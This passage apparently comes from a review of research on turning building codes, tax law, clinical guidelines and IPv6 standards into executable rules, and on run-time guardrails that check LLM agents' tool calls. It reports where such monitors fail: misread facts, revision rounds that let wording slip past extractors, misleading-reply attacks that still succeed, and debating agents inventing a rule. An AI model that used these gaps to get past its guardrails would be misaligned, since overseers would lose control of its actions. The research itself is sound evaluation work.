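If the programmer leaves out "75 <", both exceptions apply to a rise of 70 mm, and the program stops with a conflict error that somebody will notice. A programmer might naturally nest the exceptions instead, so that 1:10 replaces 1:12 at cramped existing sites, and 1:8 replaces 1:10 for rises up to 75 mm. But Catala evaluates the innermost exception first and does not check the conditions of the one around it. Unless the programmer repeats E and N in the innermost exception, the program will allow a 1:8 ramp at every new building with a rise of 70 mm, without reporting an error.

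The faulty version in the table comes from translating the exception as if it were the whole rule. Let T mean that the ramp is within the limits of the table in section 405.2. The correct constraint is

- if the slope is steeper than 1:12, then E and N and T.

The faulty one is

- if the slope is steeper than 1:12 and E, then N and T.

The second line is a true statement about section 405.2, since a steep ramp at an existing site must be necessary and within the limits. But its condition is false for every new building, so the line is vacuously true there and allows a 1:4 ramp in a new hospital. At existing sites the two constraints always give the same result, so a reviewer who tested only the exception would find nothing wrong. A solver can expose the error if someone uses it to search for a new building that violates the line. It will find none, though a rule that limits slopes should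 exclude some new buildings.

Rounding can also cause errors. If a programmer enters the 1:12 slope limit as 0.083, the program will reject a ramp of exactly 1:12, which is 0.08333. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on a testing tool for the Catala language, notes that Catala avoids such rounding by calculating with exact numbers.

Even the correct encoding reduces "necessary" to a yes or no that someone else supplies. Suppose an existing site has a rise of 70 mm and 700 mm of space for a ramp. A 1:12 ramp would need 840 mm, so some steeper slope is necessary. A 1:10 ramp would just fit, so a 1:9 slope is not necessary. The clause permits steeper slopes "where such slopes are necessary", which could refer to any slope steeper than 1:12 or only to the one proposed. Whoever enters N chooses between these readings, perhaps without realizing it.

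### Counting days

Programming libraries disagree about date calculations, which can change whether someone meets a legal deadline. Section 121 also allows the $500,000 cap to a surviving spouse who sells the home no later than two years after the death. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, added two years to February 29, 2004. Java's standard library gave February 28, 2006, and the Coreutils date program gave March 1. If a widow's spouse had died on that February 29 and she sold the home on March 1, 2006, she would get the higher cap only under the Coreutils calculation.

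Their solution separates addition from rounding. Adding two years to February 29, 2004 gives the impossible date February 29, 2006, and the programmer then chooses whether to round down, round up or stop with an error. The timing of the rounding also affects the result. Adding a year and a month to February 29, 2020 gives March 29, 2021 if the program rounds only at the end, but April 1, 2021 if it rounds up after each step.

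No single rounding setting is right for every document. The French code of civil procedure rounds deadlines down, while some European Community acts treat every month as 30 days. Monat and colleagues built an analyzer that finds calculations whose result depends on the rounding, and it found several in the Catala code for French housing benefits. Experts had written that code in a language designed to expose ambiguity, so a model translating a standard on its own could easily leave the same ambiguities.

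In UK employment disputes, a three-month limit "beginning with" March 10 ends on June 9, because the first day counts. Contacting Acas, the state conciliation service, pauses the time limit until Acas issues a certificate, after which the claimant has at least a month left. The deadline program in *Time as Structure* (2026) handles these rules. It extracts the period and its starting event from the statute, but a person confirms the counting convention once for each statute. If the program finds no starting event in the case file, or several that conflict, it returns "indeterminate" with a reason. This is safer than negation as failure, which would treat a missing date as proof that the event never happened. A deadline program may also need transitional provisions, which determine whether the old or the new edition applies.

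### Valid code and correct code

Writing such code by hand takes hours for each section of tax law, according to Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, and the French tax code is about 3,500 pages long. They tested whether language models could do the work, using 591 French legal provisions that lawyers and programmers had already translated into Catala. Each model received a provision and the hand-written declarations of the variables needed to translate it.

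| Model | Code with valid syntax | Similarity to the human version (CodeBLEU, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 2% | 2 |
| GPT-4.1, one example | 46% | 40 |
| GPT-4.1, 16 examples | 89% | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned | 93% | 61 |

So a few examples were enough to teach GPT-4.1 most of the grammar of a language it had probably hardly seen. But valid syntax means only that the code parses, and Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the generated code on cases to check its answers. CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording, structure and data flow, is a poor substitute for that test. One model's score fell because it wrote "on or before April 30" where the human version had "before May 1", although the two are equivalent. In another example, the model's code differed from the human code by only a few characters, but it applied an amount until the end of December instead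 of the end of September 2023, which is three months too long.

Some of these errors were unavoidable because the human programmers had taken dates from outside the provision given to the model. In one avoidable case, the model dropped an exception beginning with "sauf" ("except") and added a date condition of its own. That code was also ungrammatical, so a parser would have rejected it, but a parser cannot detect a missing exception in valid code. The models are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer syntax errors, which would leave a larger share of the remaining mistakes in code that runs.

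Heydari and Leowald cite the 89 percent figure as evidence that translating law into formal code is feasible. They also propose having a separate program check each translation for type errors, gaps and conflicts. The faulty ramp rule would pass all these checks. It gives a definite answer in every case and never contradicts itself, but it is wrong for new buildings. Such checks show that conclusions follow from the formalization, but not that the formalization matches the document.

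Wiles's study, published in August 2026, shows how easily such errors escape notice. The model was a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4, which Wiles asked to translate four English rules into Wolfram Language, a programming language for symbolic and mathematical work. Three of the four translations ran without any warning and were wrong:

- For a rule that anyone who is blond or has no tie on must leave the room, the code ordered everyone out. Three of the model's four tests expected that answer, so the results looked mostly right.
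- For a rule that a secretary must note down a manager's obligations, the code never checked whether the person was a manager. A comment by the model correctly predicted no obligation in one test, and the code returned one.
- For a rule that a satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station, the code measured distance along the Earth's surface. Two spacecraft 400 km apart vertically would count as touching.

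The code for the fourth rule, "Every man is obliged to run", worked, but it assumed that everyone passed to it was a man. None of the translations stated when a rule applied unless the prompt required it. Wiles accepted all three faulty translations and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. The study used one old model in one session with no repeated trials, so it cannot show how often current models make such mistakes. It does show that the usual safeguards, a successful run and a human reading the code, can both miss them.

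### The case for leaving the rule in prose

Given these errors, a developer might reasonably leave the standard in natural language and have a model read it. Lorenzo and colleagues note that Catala programmers must commit to one interpretation. The drafters of a standard, however, may have chosen "necessary" so that an inspector could consider the site. Prose also keeps "should" distinct from "shall" without a special operator. Models already follow many nested exceptions unaided, though Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that the models' accuracy could change between unannounced updates.

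Someone has to choose an interpretation whenever the rule is applied, and leaving the rule in prose only postpones the choice. A model that reads section 405.2 afresh for each drawing may interpret "such slopes" differently each time. Someone who encodes the rule makes the choice once, where a lawyer or an inspector can see it and object. Merigoux and colleagues had to state how long a year is, and whether periods of owning and living in a home may overlap, to encode a single sentence of section 121. Sergot and colleagues report that they found less ambiguity in the Nationality Act than they had expected and could usually identify the intended meaning easily. But they had no lawyer to check their interpretations, so their confidence is weaker evidence than the Catala team's experience of working with lawyers.

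Developers can also formalize a clause without formalizing every word in it. Where the Nationality Act requires good character, the Prolog program could return a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A ramp checker could likewise calculate the limits, show an inspector the clause, and ask whether lack of space makes the steeper slope necessary. This works because most of section 405.2 is arithmetic. If a clause only requires "appropriate measures", the program would contain little more than the question, and the developer might as well leave the clause in prose.

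## Clinical guidelines, building codes and protocol standards as executable rules

In 2026, researchers in medicine, construction and computer networking tested whether language models could turn real standards into rules that a program can run. Strong models now write valid code for most clauses. The code goes wrong mainly where a clause depends on something not recorded directly in the patient record, building model or packet log, even if the clause is a single sentence.

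### Cancer guidelines

Gupta and colleagues converted the parts of NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines that deal with diagnosis and staging. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rules in answer-set programming, a form of logic in which each rule gives a conclusion and then its conditions. One sample rule tells clinicians to offer patients with obstructive jaundice a CT scan set up for the pancreas:

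```
offer("pancreatic protocol CT") :- have("obstructive jaundice")
```

The model worked in three steps:

1. It listed the constants, which are the diseases, symptoms, procedures and other things that the guideline mentions.
2. It defined the predicates, which are relations such as `have` and `offer`.
3. It wrote the rules, using the constants and predicates from the first two steps.

All three prompts contained the same six worked examples, and a reviewer could correct the output of one step before running the next.

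This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians read each rule alongside the original recommendation and a plain-English paraphrase. They found most of the translations correct and agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.72 for both guidelines). The model rarely invented anything, probably because it could use only terms it had already listed. In the pancreatic rules it did so once, changing an ordinary CT scan to a pancreatic protocol CT, a phrase that appears often in the surrounding text.

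The worked examples may matter more than the three steps. Without examples, Claude could not write a valid program. With the examples and a single step, it did worse on pancreatic cancer than with three steps but slightly better on lung cancer, and Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods. Lung cancer is the fairer test because all six examples came from the pancreatic guideline, and its rules were worse than those for pancreatic cancer.

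The three-step method left fewer lung cancer recommendations untranslated. Gupta and colleagues consider this desirable because a partly wrong rule is easier to correct than a missing one. That holds only if somebody reviews the rules. Otherwise, the software gives wrong advice where it would have given none if the rule were missing.

Most of the errors were omissions, such as the missing "urgent". The scoring may have been lenient about them, because the category for missing information was for translations that were incomplete "but still clinically effective". The model also had trouble with sequence. NICE recommends a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct, but the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure, so a hospital could follow the resulting rule and still do the scan too late. The model also left out some advice to organizations.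 NICE wants every cancer alliance, a regional group of cancer services, to have a system for rapid access to PET-CT scans, but a program that considers one patient at a time cannot represent that requirement.

The model also stored some long phrases as single constants, such as "enhancing solid component in the cyst". The program cannot infer from this constant that the patient has a cyst, so a rule about cysts would apply only if somebody recorded the cyst as a separate fact.

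For the test on 20 patient histories, Claude read each history together with the finished program and listed the patient's facts in the program's terms. About one in ten of the solver's recommendations was unwarranted (precision 0.894), and recall was 0.766, giving an F1 of 0.825. Recall varied a good deal between patients (standard deviation 0.19). The test compared lists of recommendations, so it probably could not have detected a scan and a drainage in the wrong order.

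### Triage rules written without a guideline

Models are much less reliable when they have no text to translate. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked eight models to write triage rules for COVID-19 patients and compared the results with PiMS, a system that clinicians developed and two hospitals used. Its 41 rules classify patients as red (high risk), amber, green (low risk) or uncertain.

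In the first round, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose the variables themselves, and many of their rules concerned masks, curfews and hospital capacity instead of the patient. Even with the best prompt, only 6 of 20 rule sets used variables that the researchers could compare with those in PiMS, and the most accurate of these rule sets matched the PiMS result in 26 percent of cases.

In the second round, the prompts listed the variables. The researchers ran each prompt ten times and applied the resulting rules to 3,277 assessments of 109 patients. Average agreement with PiMS ranged from 32 percent for Gemini, told to act as a clinician, to 82 percent for Grok-4, guided through a series of prompts. Single runs varied far more, and the rules Claude 4 Sonnet wrote from one unchanged prompt agreed with PiMS in 2 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the run.

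Missing data was a particular problem for the generated rule sets. PiMS starts from amber and assigns "uncertain" when readings are missing, but some of the rule sets never assigned "uncertain" and others used it as the default.

These models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. The scores also measure agreement with PiMS's automatic verdicts, not with the nurses who reviewed and could override them, so a generated rule that corrected a PiMS mistake would count as wrong. Even with newer models, a rule written from a model's general knowledge would be hard to review because it has no source passage to compare it with. A clinician reviewing a NICE rule can put it beside its recommendation and see that "urgent" is missing.

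### From a building clause to a check

Automatic checks of a building design use a building information model, a digital description in which every door, wall and room is an object. Each object has properties, such as a width, and relations to other objects, such as the rooms a door connects. A compiled clause is a program that selects the objects the clause covers, reads or calculates the relevant properties and relations, and lists the objects that break the rule.

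Finding the objects a rule refers to can take more code than applying the rule's limit. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) describes a check based on the International Building Code. It requires window sills to be at least 36 inches high where the drop outside is more than 72 inches. The software doesn't provide a value for that drop, so the code finds the rooms on either side of each window and calculates the drop from the window's position. In the test building, 134 of 182 windows failed, and a manual check confirmed the results.

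That check was one of six stored in the system. Gemini 3 Pro matched all 30 differently worded requests to the right stored check. Alnuzha and Bloch then had it write four new checks, five times each, from one-sentence requests.

| Request | Correct checks, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Concrete beams have a span-to-depth ratio below 20 | 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outward | 3 |
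| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or plumbing fixtures | 1 |

Of the 20 attempts, 14 succeeded. In five of the six failures, the code ran but gave wrong verdicts. The system returns compiler errors to the model so that it can try again, but compiling the code does not detect mistakes such as the wrong opening direction for a door.

Even some of the successes need qualification. Every bathroom door in the test building already opened outward, so a check that never reported a violation would have counted as correct. The door-width code matched the request, but the ADA Standards apply to the clear opening between the face of the open door and the stop, which is narrower than the door. A program that reads the door's width property could therefore pass doors that violate the standard.

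Once a designer approves a check, the system stores it and runs the same code on later projects without calling the model again. This makes checks easy to reuse, but any error in a check carries over to later projects. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest first testing each check on a building model that contains deliberate violations, which would expose a door-swing check that never reports a violation.

### Checks that move between buildings

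Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann (2026), in *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions*, tested reuse more severely, with 16 rules and 12 buildings. Several of the rules came from US accessibility standards. An agent based on GLM-4.7 wrote each check by running and revising its code on four training buildings. A second agent examined the errors on four validation buildings and gave hints without identifying the objects involved, so that the first agent could not list them in its code. The last four buildings were used for testing. Solibri, a commercial checking program, supplied the correct answers.

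| What the rule needs | Rules | F1, training | F1, validation | F1, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values | 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Calculated values or relations | 7 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Additional geometry | 6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All rules | 16 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Scores for the simplest rules fell the most on unseen buildings. A check on slab thickness scored 1.00 in training and 0 in the test, where the property had the German label "Dicke" (thickness). Riser heights were also unreliable, because the value was 0.55 meters in one property and 0.18 meters in another source. So the perfect scores for beams and doors in Alnuzha and Bloch's trials may depend partly on consistent labels. Their successful checks also gave correct results on a second building, but one more building covers only a few of the ways architects label things.

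Checks that depended on relations between building elements were reliable only if the building model recorded those relations. Three checks, including one that doors and windows are on the same floor as their wall, made no errors on the training or unseen buildings. But a check that large rooms have at least two doors found only 4 of 25 violations in the unseen buildings, because the links it used between rooms and doors were incomplete or missing.

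The agent did worst on rules that needed additional geometry, such as the area a door sweeps through, and often replaced the real shapes with simple boxes or sample points. Fuchs and colleagues argue that geometry itself is not the obstacle, because the check for a wheelchair turning circle scored 1.00 on the unseen buildings. But those buildings contained only two violations of that rule, and the same check found 1 of 22 violations on the validation buildings.

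Some of the low scores may come from the answer key, because Solibri's rules contain conditions that the prompt did not spell out. For instance, its rule about objects wrongly placed inside a room also flags rooms that do not properly touch the surface below, so an agent could follow its instructions and still disagree with Solibri.

### Restricting the model's vocabulary

Donkers and Petrova (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic AI Pipeline for Generating SHACL-Based Digital Building Regulations*, tried to prevent errors by giving the model fewer choices. Their pipeline translates Dutch building regulations into SHACL, a web standard for checking linked data. It supplies Gemini 2.5 Flash with code templates and with terms from existing vocabularies for buildings and fire safety. The model matches the regulation's words to these terms, writes the rule in logic, and only then writes the code. Every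 rule has the same form, with exceptions as an alternative way to comply:

- if the condition holds, then the requirement or an exception holds.

Writing the logic first keeps the condition separate from the requirement. Models tend to mix up the two when they write SHACL directly. The ramp rule that allowed a 1:4 slope in a new hospital contained this mistake, because "existing site" had moved into the condition.

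Seven of the eight sets of provisions produced working code. One of them limits both the number of caravans in a fire compartment and their total floor area. However, Donkers and Petrova had chosen provisions that their vocabulary covered, and they tested each translation on only one compliant and one non-compliant example.

The eighth set failed because the model mishandled an exception. The regulation requires rooms to be in a fire compartment, but exempts certain light industrial buildings for growing or storing crops. The model treated this use as a property of the room instead of the building, so in practice no room would match the exception and the program would report violations in exempt buildings. The code was valid, and the mistake was hard to spot even in the flowchart that the pipeline draws for reviewers. The pipeline also had difficulty with nested exceptions, and it cannot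 follow a reference to another article unless someone includes that article's text.

### Training on existing code

Developers can also train a model on rules that programmers have already written as code. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, used 732 pairs of Singapore regulations and working code. They reduced the code to skeletons showing only the names, inputs and arrangement of its classes and functions. Then they trained Mistral 7B, a small model, to write these skeletons, leaving programmers to fill in the rest.

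After ordinary training, they used reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 skeletons for a regulation, and a program scores each one by its overlap with the reference:

J = |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R|

G is the set of definitions in the generated skeleton, and R is the set in the reference. If R contains A, B and C, and G contains A, B and D, the score is 2/4. Training makes skeletons that score above the group's average more likely. The program also deducts points for invalid syntax and very short answers. When Shi and colleagues removed these deductions, the model began producing invalid code and single empty functions.

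For one version of the model, reinforcement learning reduced the number of structural edits needed to match the reference by 21 percent, from 29.2 to 23.0. But longer ordinary training reached 24.4 without reinforcement learning. The best result with reinforcement learning was 22.2, only about 9 percent lower.

The trained model also came closer to the reference than Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and three other general models, each shown one or two similar examples. Part of this lead probably comes from learning how one project named its functions. Some test items also share a regulation or a skeleton with the training set.

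More importantly, the score doesn't measure whether the code enforces what the rule requires. A skeleton for the ramp clause might contain `GetRunningSlope()` and `CheckRampSlope()`, and it would be the same whether the missing code allowed a slope of 1:12 or 1:8. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded structure rather than functional correctness, and suggest basing a future reward on running the finished checks on test buildings.

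LLM-FuncMapper, a system from 2023, gave the model a library of 66 prewritten functions for common operations, and the model chose the ones each clause needed. Shi and colleagues report that its top five suggestions included 82 percent of the relevant functions. The model doesn't have to devise its own geometric calculations, but the system can't handle a clause that needs a function outside the library until someone writes that function.

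### Internet packets

Protocol standards are already closer to code. The Requests for Comments (RFCs) that define the internet protocol IPv6 specify the size and permitted values of the fields in each packet, the unit in which data travels. In *AICCE*, Rahman, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had 16 models turn these documents into Python checks. An agent for each section writes one-line conditions, another agent combines them into a script, and a reviewer agent checks the script for up to 20 rounds. A packet complies only if it meets every condition.

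For the test, the researchers took 1,500 packets from real traffic, assumed they were valid, and altered 300 of them to introduce one to three violations each. The two most accurate scripts, written by OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, had almost the same accuracy, but their published precision and recall imply that they made opposite errors.

| Script | Accuracy | Valid packets rejected (of 1,200) | Altered packets missed (of 300) |
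|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.7% | About 47 | 3 or 4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 0 | About 51 |
| Accepts every packet | 80.0% | 0 | 300 |

Someone searching traffic for hidden messages would prefer o1's script, while a network operator who blocks every rejected packet might prefer GPT-4o's. Several weaker models did worse than accepting every packet. Four wrote scripts that rejected every packet, which a single wrong condition can cause, and two never produced a working script.

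The paper also compares these scripts with older machine-learning methods, but the F1 score of 0.979 for o1's script is for recognizing valid packets, while the older methods' scores are for recognizing altered ones. For recognizing altered packets, o1's script would score about 0.92, still better than the best older method's 0.84.

It is hard to tell how much the models learned from the RFCs, because they also received a curated file of general IPv6 rules, and Rahman and colleagues report no run without it. The violations also suited the method because they were errors that one row of data can reveal, such as a version number other than 6 or a flow label longer than 20 bits. Routers must also reduce a packet's hop limit by one each time they forward it, but one row shows only whether the number is within range. Rahman and colleagues also prompted the model to leave out any rule about a field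 that the data lack.

In AICCE's other mode, the models judge each packet directly and debate doubtful cases. With o1, this was 99.8 percent accurate but took about 21 seconds per packet. The instructions for this mode forbid rejecting a packet because of a "should" or a "may". The instructions for writing scripts lack this rule, so a script could turn a recommendation into a requirement.

Debate can also lead an agent to invent a rule. A flow label of zero is valid, and Llama 3.1 8B initially accepted a packet that had one. In the version with debate, one of 16 agents expressed slight doubt about the label. After two rounds, that agent considered it a violation, and the system rejected the packet.

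### Which clauses survive

The same kinds of clause cause trouble in different domains, although no study tested all of them.

| Kind of clause | Cancer guidelines | Buildings | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a recorded value | Usually kept | Kept, but can fail when labels change | Kept by stronger models |
| Relation between recorded items | Usually kept | Kept if the building model records it | Kept by stronger models |
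| Shape or free space | Not applicable | Usually wrong | Not applicable |
| Order of events | Lost | Not tested | Not visible in one packet |
| Advice to an organization | Left out | Not tested | Not tested |

A clause's logical complexity is a poor predictor of whether it will translate correctly. The caravan rule combines a count with a sum of areas and its translation worked, while "Bathroom doors open outward" has a single condition and failed in two of five attempts. For the caravan rule, the researchers had already listed each unit and its area in the data, whereas the door check had to work out a direction from a model of a real building. Developers can therefore predict many failures before translating a rule by checking which field or recorded relation would settle each condition.

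Some conditions have no such field. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a system by Iversen and Huang that handled geometric requirements from 130 clauses of the Norwegian building regulations but still required the designer to enter facts such as a room's intended use. The exception for crop buildings requires the same sort of fact, as do many clinical recommendations that depend on what a clinician suspects.

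Clauses that do not fit the data are often left out before accuracy is measured. Claude left some NICE recommendations untranslated, AICCE's prompts exclude rules about missing fields, and Donkers and Petrova removed provisions outside their vocabulary before they began. An accuracy of 97 percent therefore applies only to the part of the standard included in the program. Developers can find the omitted clauses with a check like the one in *Beyond Similarity*, which looks for normative passages that have no rule, and list them for the inspector, clinician or network engineer who has to apply them by hand.

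## Matching facts to rules while a system runs

A rule can match its clause exactly and still produce the wrong behavior if a person or system misjudges whether a case satisfies the rule's terms. The NICE rule is to offer a pancreatic CT scan to a patient who has "obstructive jaundice". A doctor's note may record yellow eyes, dark urine and a dilated bile duct without using that phrase. Another note may use the phrase about an episode that a surgeon treated years ago. Deciding which of these patients the rule covers is called fact matching, and most of the errors in the test on pancreatic cancer histories came from this step.

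The program also needs a term for every fact that matters. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating prose into temporal logic, identifies gaps in this vocabulary as the main limitation in formalizing driving law. For example, a program cannot take a blocked view of a crossing into account if it has no term for it, however good the car's sensors are.

### The run-time loop

A guardrail that runs compiled rules repeats the same steps for every answer or action:

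1. A model proposes an answer, or an agent proposes a tool call such as a refund, and the surrounding software holds it back.
2. Code or another model extracts the facts that the rules mention.
3. A solver or an ordinary program applies the rules to those facts and returns a verdict.
4. The system allows the proposal, blocks it, repairs it, returns it to the model with an explanation, or escalates it to a person.

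Some designs do not block actions that break the rules. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a system for financial agents that puts the formal rules into the agent's prompt as guidance instead of checking the output afterwards, so an agent that disregards the guidance can still act.

Designs that keep the gate differ mainly in where they get the facts. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guardrail for agents that handle orders, flights and phone accounts. Its policies are in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each tool call, the software takes a snapshot of the company's database and derives the facts from it and from a log of earlier events. The agent cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that the customer has agreed. The decision has the form

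- allow, if and only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule produced an error.

Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to read an order's status before changing the order.

In *interwhen* (2026), Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a checking function for each rule in a policy document. Code reads the tool's name and arguments from the proposed call, and a small language model extracts anything else from the user's messages. Most checks run alongside the agent's reasoning, so they cause little delay, but a call that would change data is held until its check finishes. The system stops working on a task after five failed corrections.

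Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, verify a chatbot's answers against a policy. A language model translates the policy into logic in advance. At run time, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. By default, the system approves an answer only if all three translations agree.

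The solver can find combinations that a model reading the policy misses. In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 will cover admission to a park, and the chatbot answers no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, but buying credits lowers the cost to $35.34, even though using them reduces the discount. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both old by late 2026, judged the chatbot's answer correct.

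*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) relies more on models. It compiles a policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions, called predicates, to small models and combines their answers. The program can do exact checks itself, such as counting the words in a message. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and revises the program, and other calls to the same model generate cases where the program might depart from the policy.

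### Missing and misjudged facts

| System | Source of the facts | If a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Database, event log and confirmation records | Blocks the call |
| interwhen | Tool call and user's messages | Returns "unknown" and lets the agent continue |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Three translations of the question and answer | Reports that the answer could be right or wrong, with an example of each |
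| SCOPE | Small models' answers to narrow questions | The model still has to choose a label, usually yes or no |

If nobody had measured the space at an old building, a guardrail like LeanGuard would block a steep ramp, while one like interwhen would let a design agent draw it. Blocking suits the ramp clause because the steeper slope is an exception that somebody should have to justify. The same default would wrongly deny citizenship to the abandoned newborn in the British Nationality Act, who counts as a citizen unless somebody shows the contrary. The right default therefore depends on the clause, and a single default for the whole guardrail will misapply some clauses.

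Extraction can be very accurate when the facts are explicit. Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 tool calls that code parsed directly, and none in 398 values that the small model took from users' messages. Those values included phone numbers, countries and travel status, which are much easier to extract than a lack of space or a diagnosis. Even low error rates accumulate. If a rule depends on ten facts and the system reads each correctly 99 percent of the time, it will get all ten right only about 90 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

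A single misjudged predicate can reverse the verdict. A policy in Mazza and Levi's tests requires an agent to bring in a human once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. A message does not count if it adds "new information that changes the situation". In one test conversation, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived, then reports that the tracking page shows somebody signed for it, and later asks again. The second message turns a late parcel into a disputed delivery, so it should not count. But an early version of the program had the small model check whether the new information changed what the customer "fundamentally needs". The model counted the message, so the program wrongly concluded that the agent should have called in a human.

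The code that combined the answers was correct, and the log showed which predicate had failed. Such a log makes errors easier to find than when a model reads the whole policy and returns only a verdict. The compiled programs' verdicts are also more stable. On one task, two open-weight models running the compiled program changed 5 to 7 percent of their results at least once in five runs, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.5 reading the full policy. However, a badly worded predicate can produce the same wrong answer every time. With GPT-5.4 nano answering the predicates, the programs scored 78 to 87 percent on four tasks, compared with 38 to 60 percent when the same model read the policies directly.

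### Revising and repairing blocked proposals

Explaining a denial helps agents recover from it, but recovery is still uncommon. Agents using LeanGuard eventually carried out 9.1 percent of denied actions properly when they were told which rule had failed and given a hint, compared with 5.5 percent when they were told only that the call had not run.

Sankar and colleagues also tried repairing calls without the model. Their software searches for a similar call and proves that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values in the call, mostly by redirecting a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search only after the trials ended, so no agent received a repair. An allowed call may still differ from what the customer wanted, so the software also needs rules about which changes preserve that intent.

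A less obvious risk of returning an answer for revision is that each attempt gives the model another chance to produce wording that the extractor misreads. On policies from six companies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that Amazon's system approved from 9 to 46 percent, but the same system had also supplied the feedback for those revisions. In a separate test on public documents, with up to ten rounds, the published figures imply that other automated judges rejected between 26 and 43 percent of the answers the system had approved. Those judges make mistakes too, but the disagreement is large enough that developers should have people check a sample of revised answers.

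### What the success figures measure

Bayless and colleagues reported that Amazon's system "exceeds 99% soundness". In the later conference version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, with these results:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
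| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 percent. A guardrail that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Of the answers the system approved, 94.4 percent were correct. It approved only 14.9 percent of the correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.4 percent.

An and colleagues chose this measure because companies with thousands of daily conversations want to know how often a customer will receive a wrong approval. They also report recall, and argue that an answer that isn't approved can be revised or sent to a human. That is a fair argument for a cautious guardrail, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular approval needs to know that 94.4 percent of approvals were correct. Requiring three matching translations instead of one made the system more cautious, reducing wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct ones from 317 to 169.

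Nobody had corrected the translated policies in that test. When people spent several hours revising the translation of one airline's refund policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and recall rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. The policy denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but makes exceptions elsewhere, including for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation had turned these passages into contradictory rules, a familiar kind of extraction error. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people revising the policy, so the improvement may be smaller on unseen questions.

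LeanGuard's main result, that no call forbidden by its Lean policy ran, is true by construction. It is more useful when compared with unguarded agents, which made at least 33 such calls in 1,390 customer-service conversations. A language model judge also checked conversations against the original prose policy, and it flagged 6.5 percent of those with the guardrail and 9.7 percent of those without it. Some of the flags in guarded conversations were the judge's mistakes, while others concerned requirements that the Lean policy had left out, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

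The guardrail's effect on task success depended on what it allowed agents to do. In customer service, task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions, the guardrail cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the version in this test let agents read data but not change it, so success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

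The interwhen results show that an agent can score higher when its checks enforce something other than the document. Checks generated from a telecom policy raised a Qwen3 agent's success rate from 32 to 42 percent. Adding rules based on recorded runs raised it to 71 percent, and adding checks for the actions each request required raised it to 88 percent. The recorded runs had shown, for example, that the benchmark required agents to add exactly 2 gigabytes of data where the policy said "at most 2GB". A company can correct its own policy after such a discovery, but a developer implementing a published standard cannot faithfully turn a maximum into an exact amount.

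### What a proof covers

Let *c* be the real case, *o* the facts supplied to the guardrail, and *R* the rule as written in Lean. LeanGuard's theorem establishes that

- if the guardrail allows an action, then *R*(*o*) holds.

Conformity to a standard *S* requires more:

- if the guardrail allows an action, then *S*(*c*) holds.

The second statement follows from the first only if *o* describes *c* correctly and *R* agrees with *S*, and the proof establishes neither condition. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that every consequential call must pass through the guardrail. The guardrail does not cover harmful text, and attacks that needed only a misleading reply, with no tool call, still succeeded in 30 percent of guarded conversations.

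The Lean version of interwhen has similar limits. Its proofs connect each checking function to a formal specification, but a person still has to compare that specification with the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) divides the work similarly. An exact program checks the generated rules for invalid syntax and contradictions, but a language model judges whether they preserve the source text's meaning.

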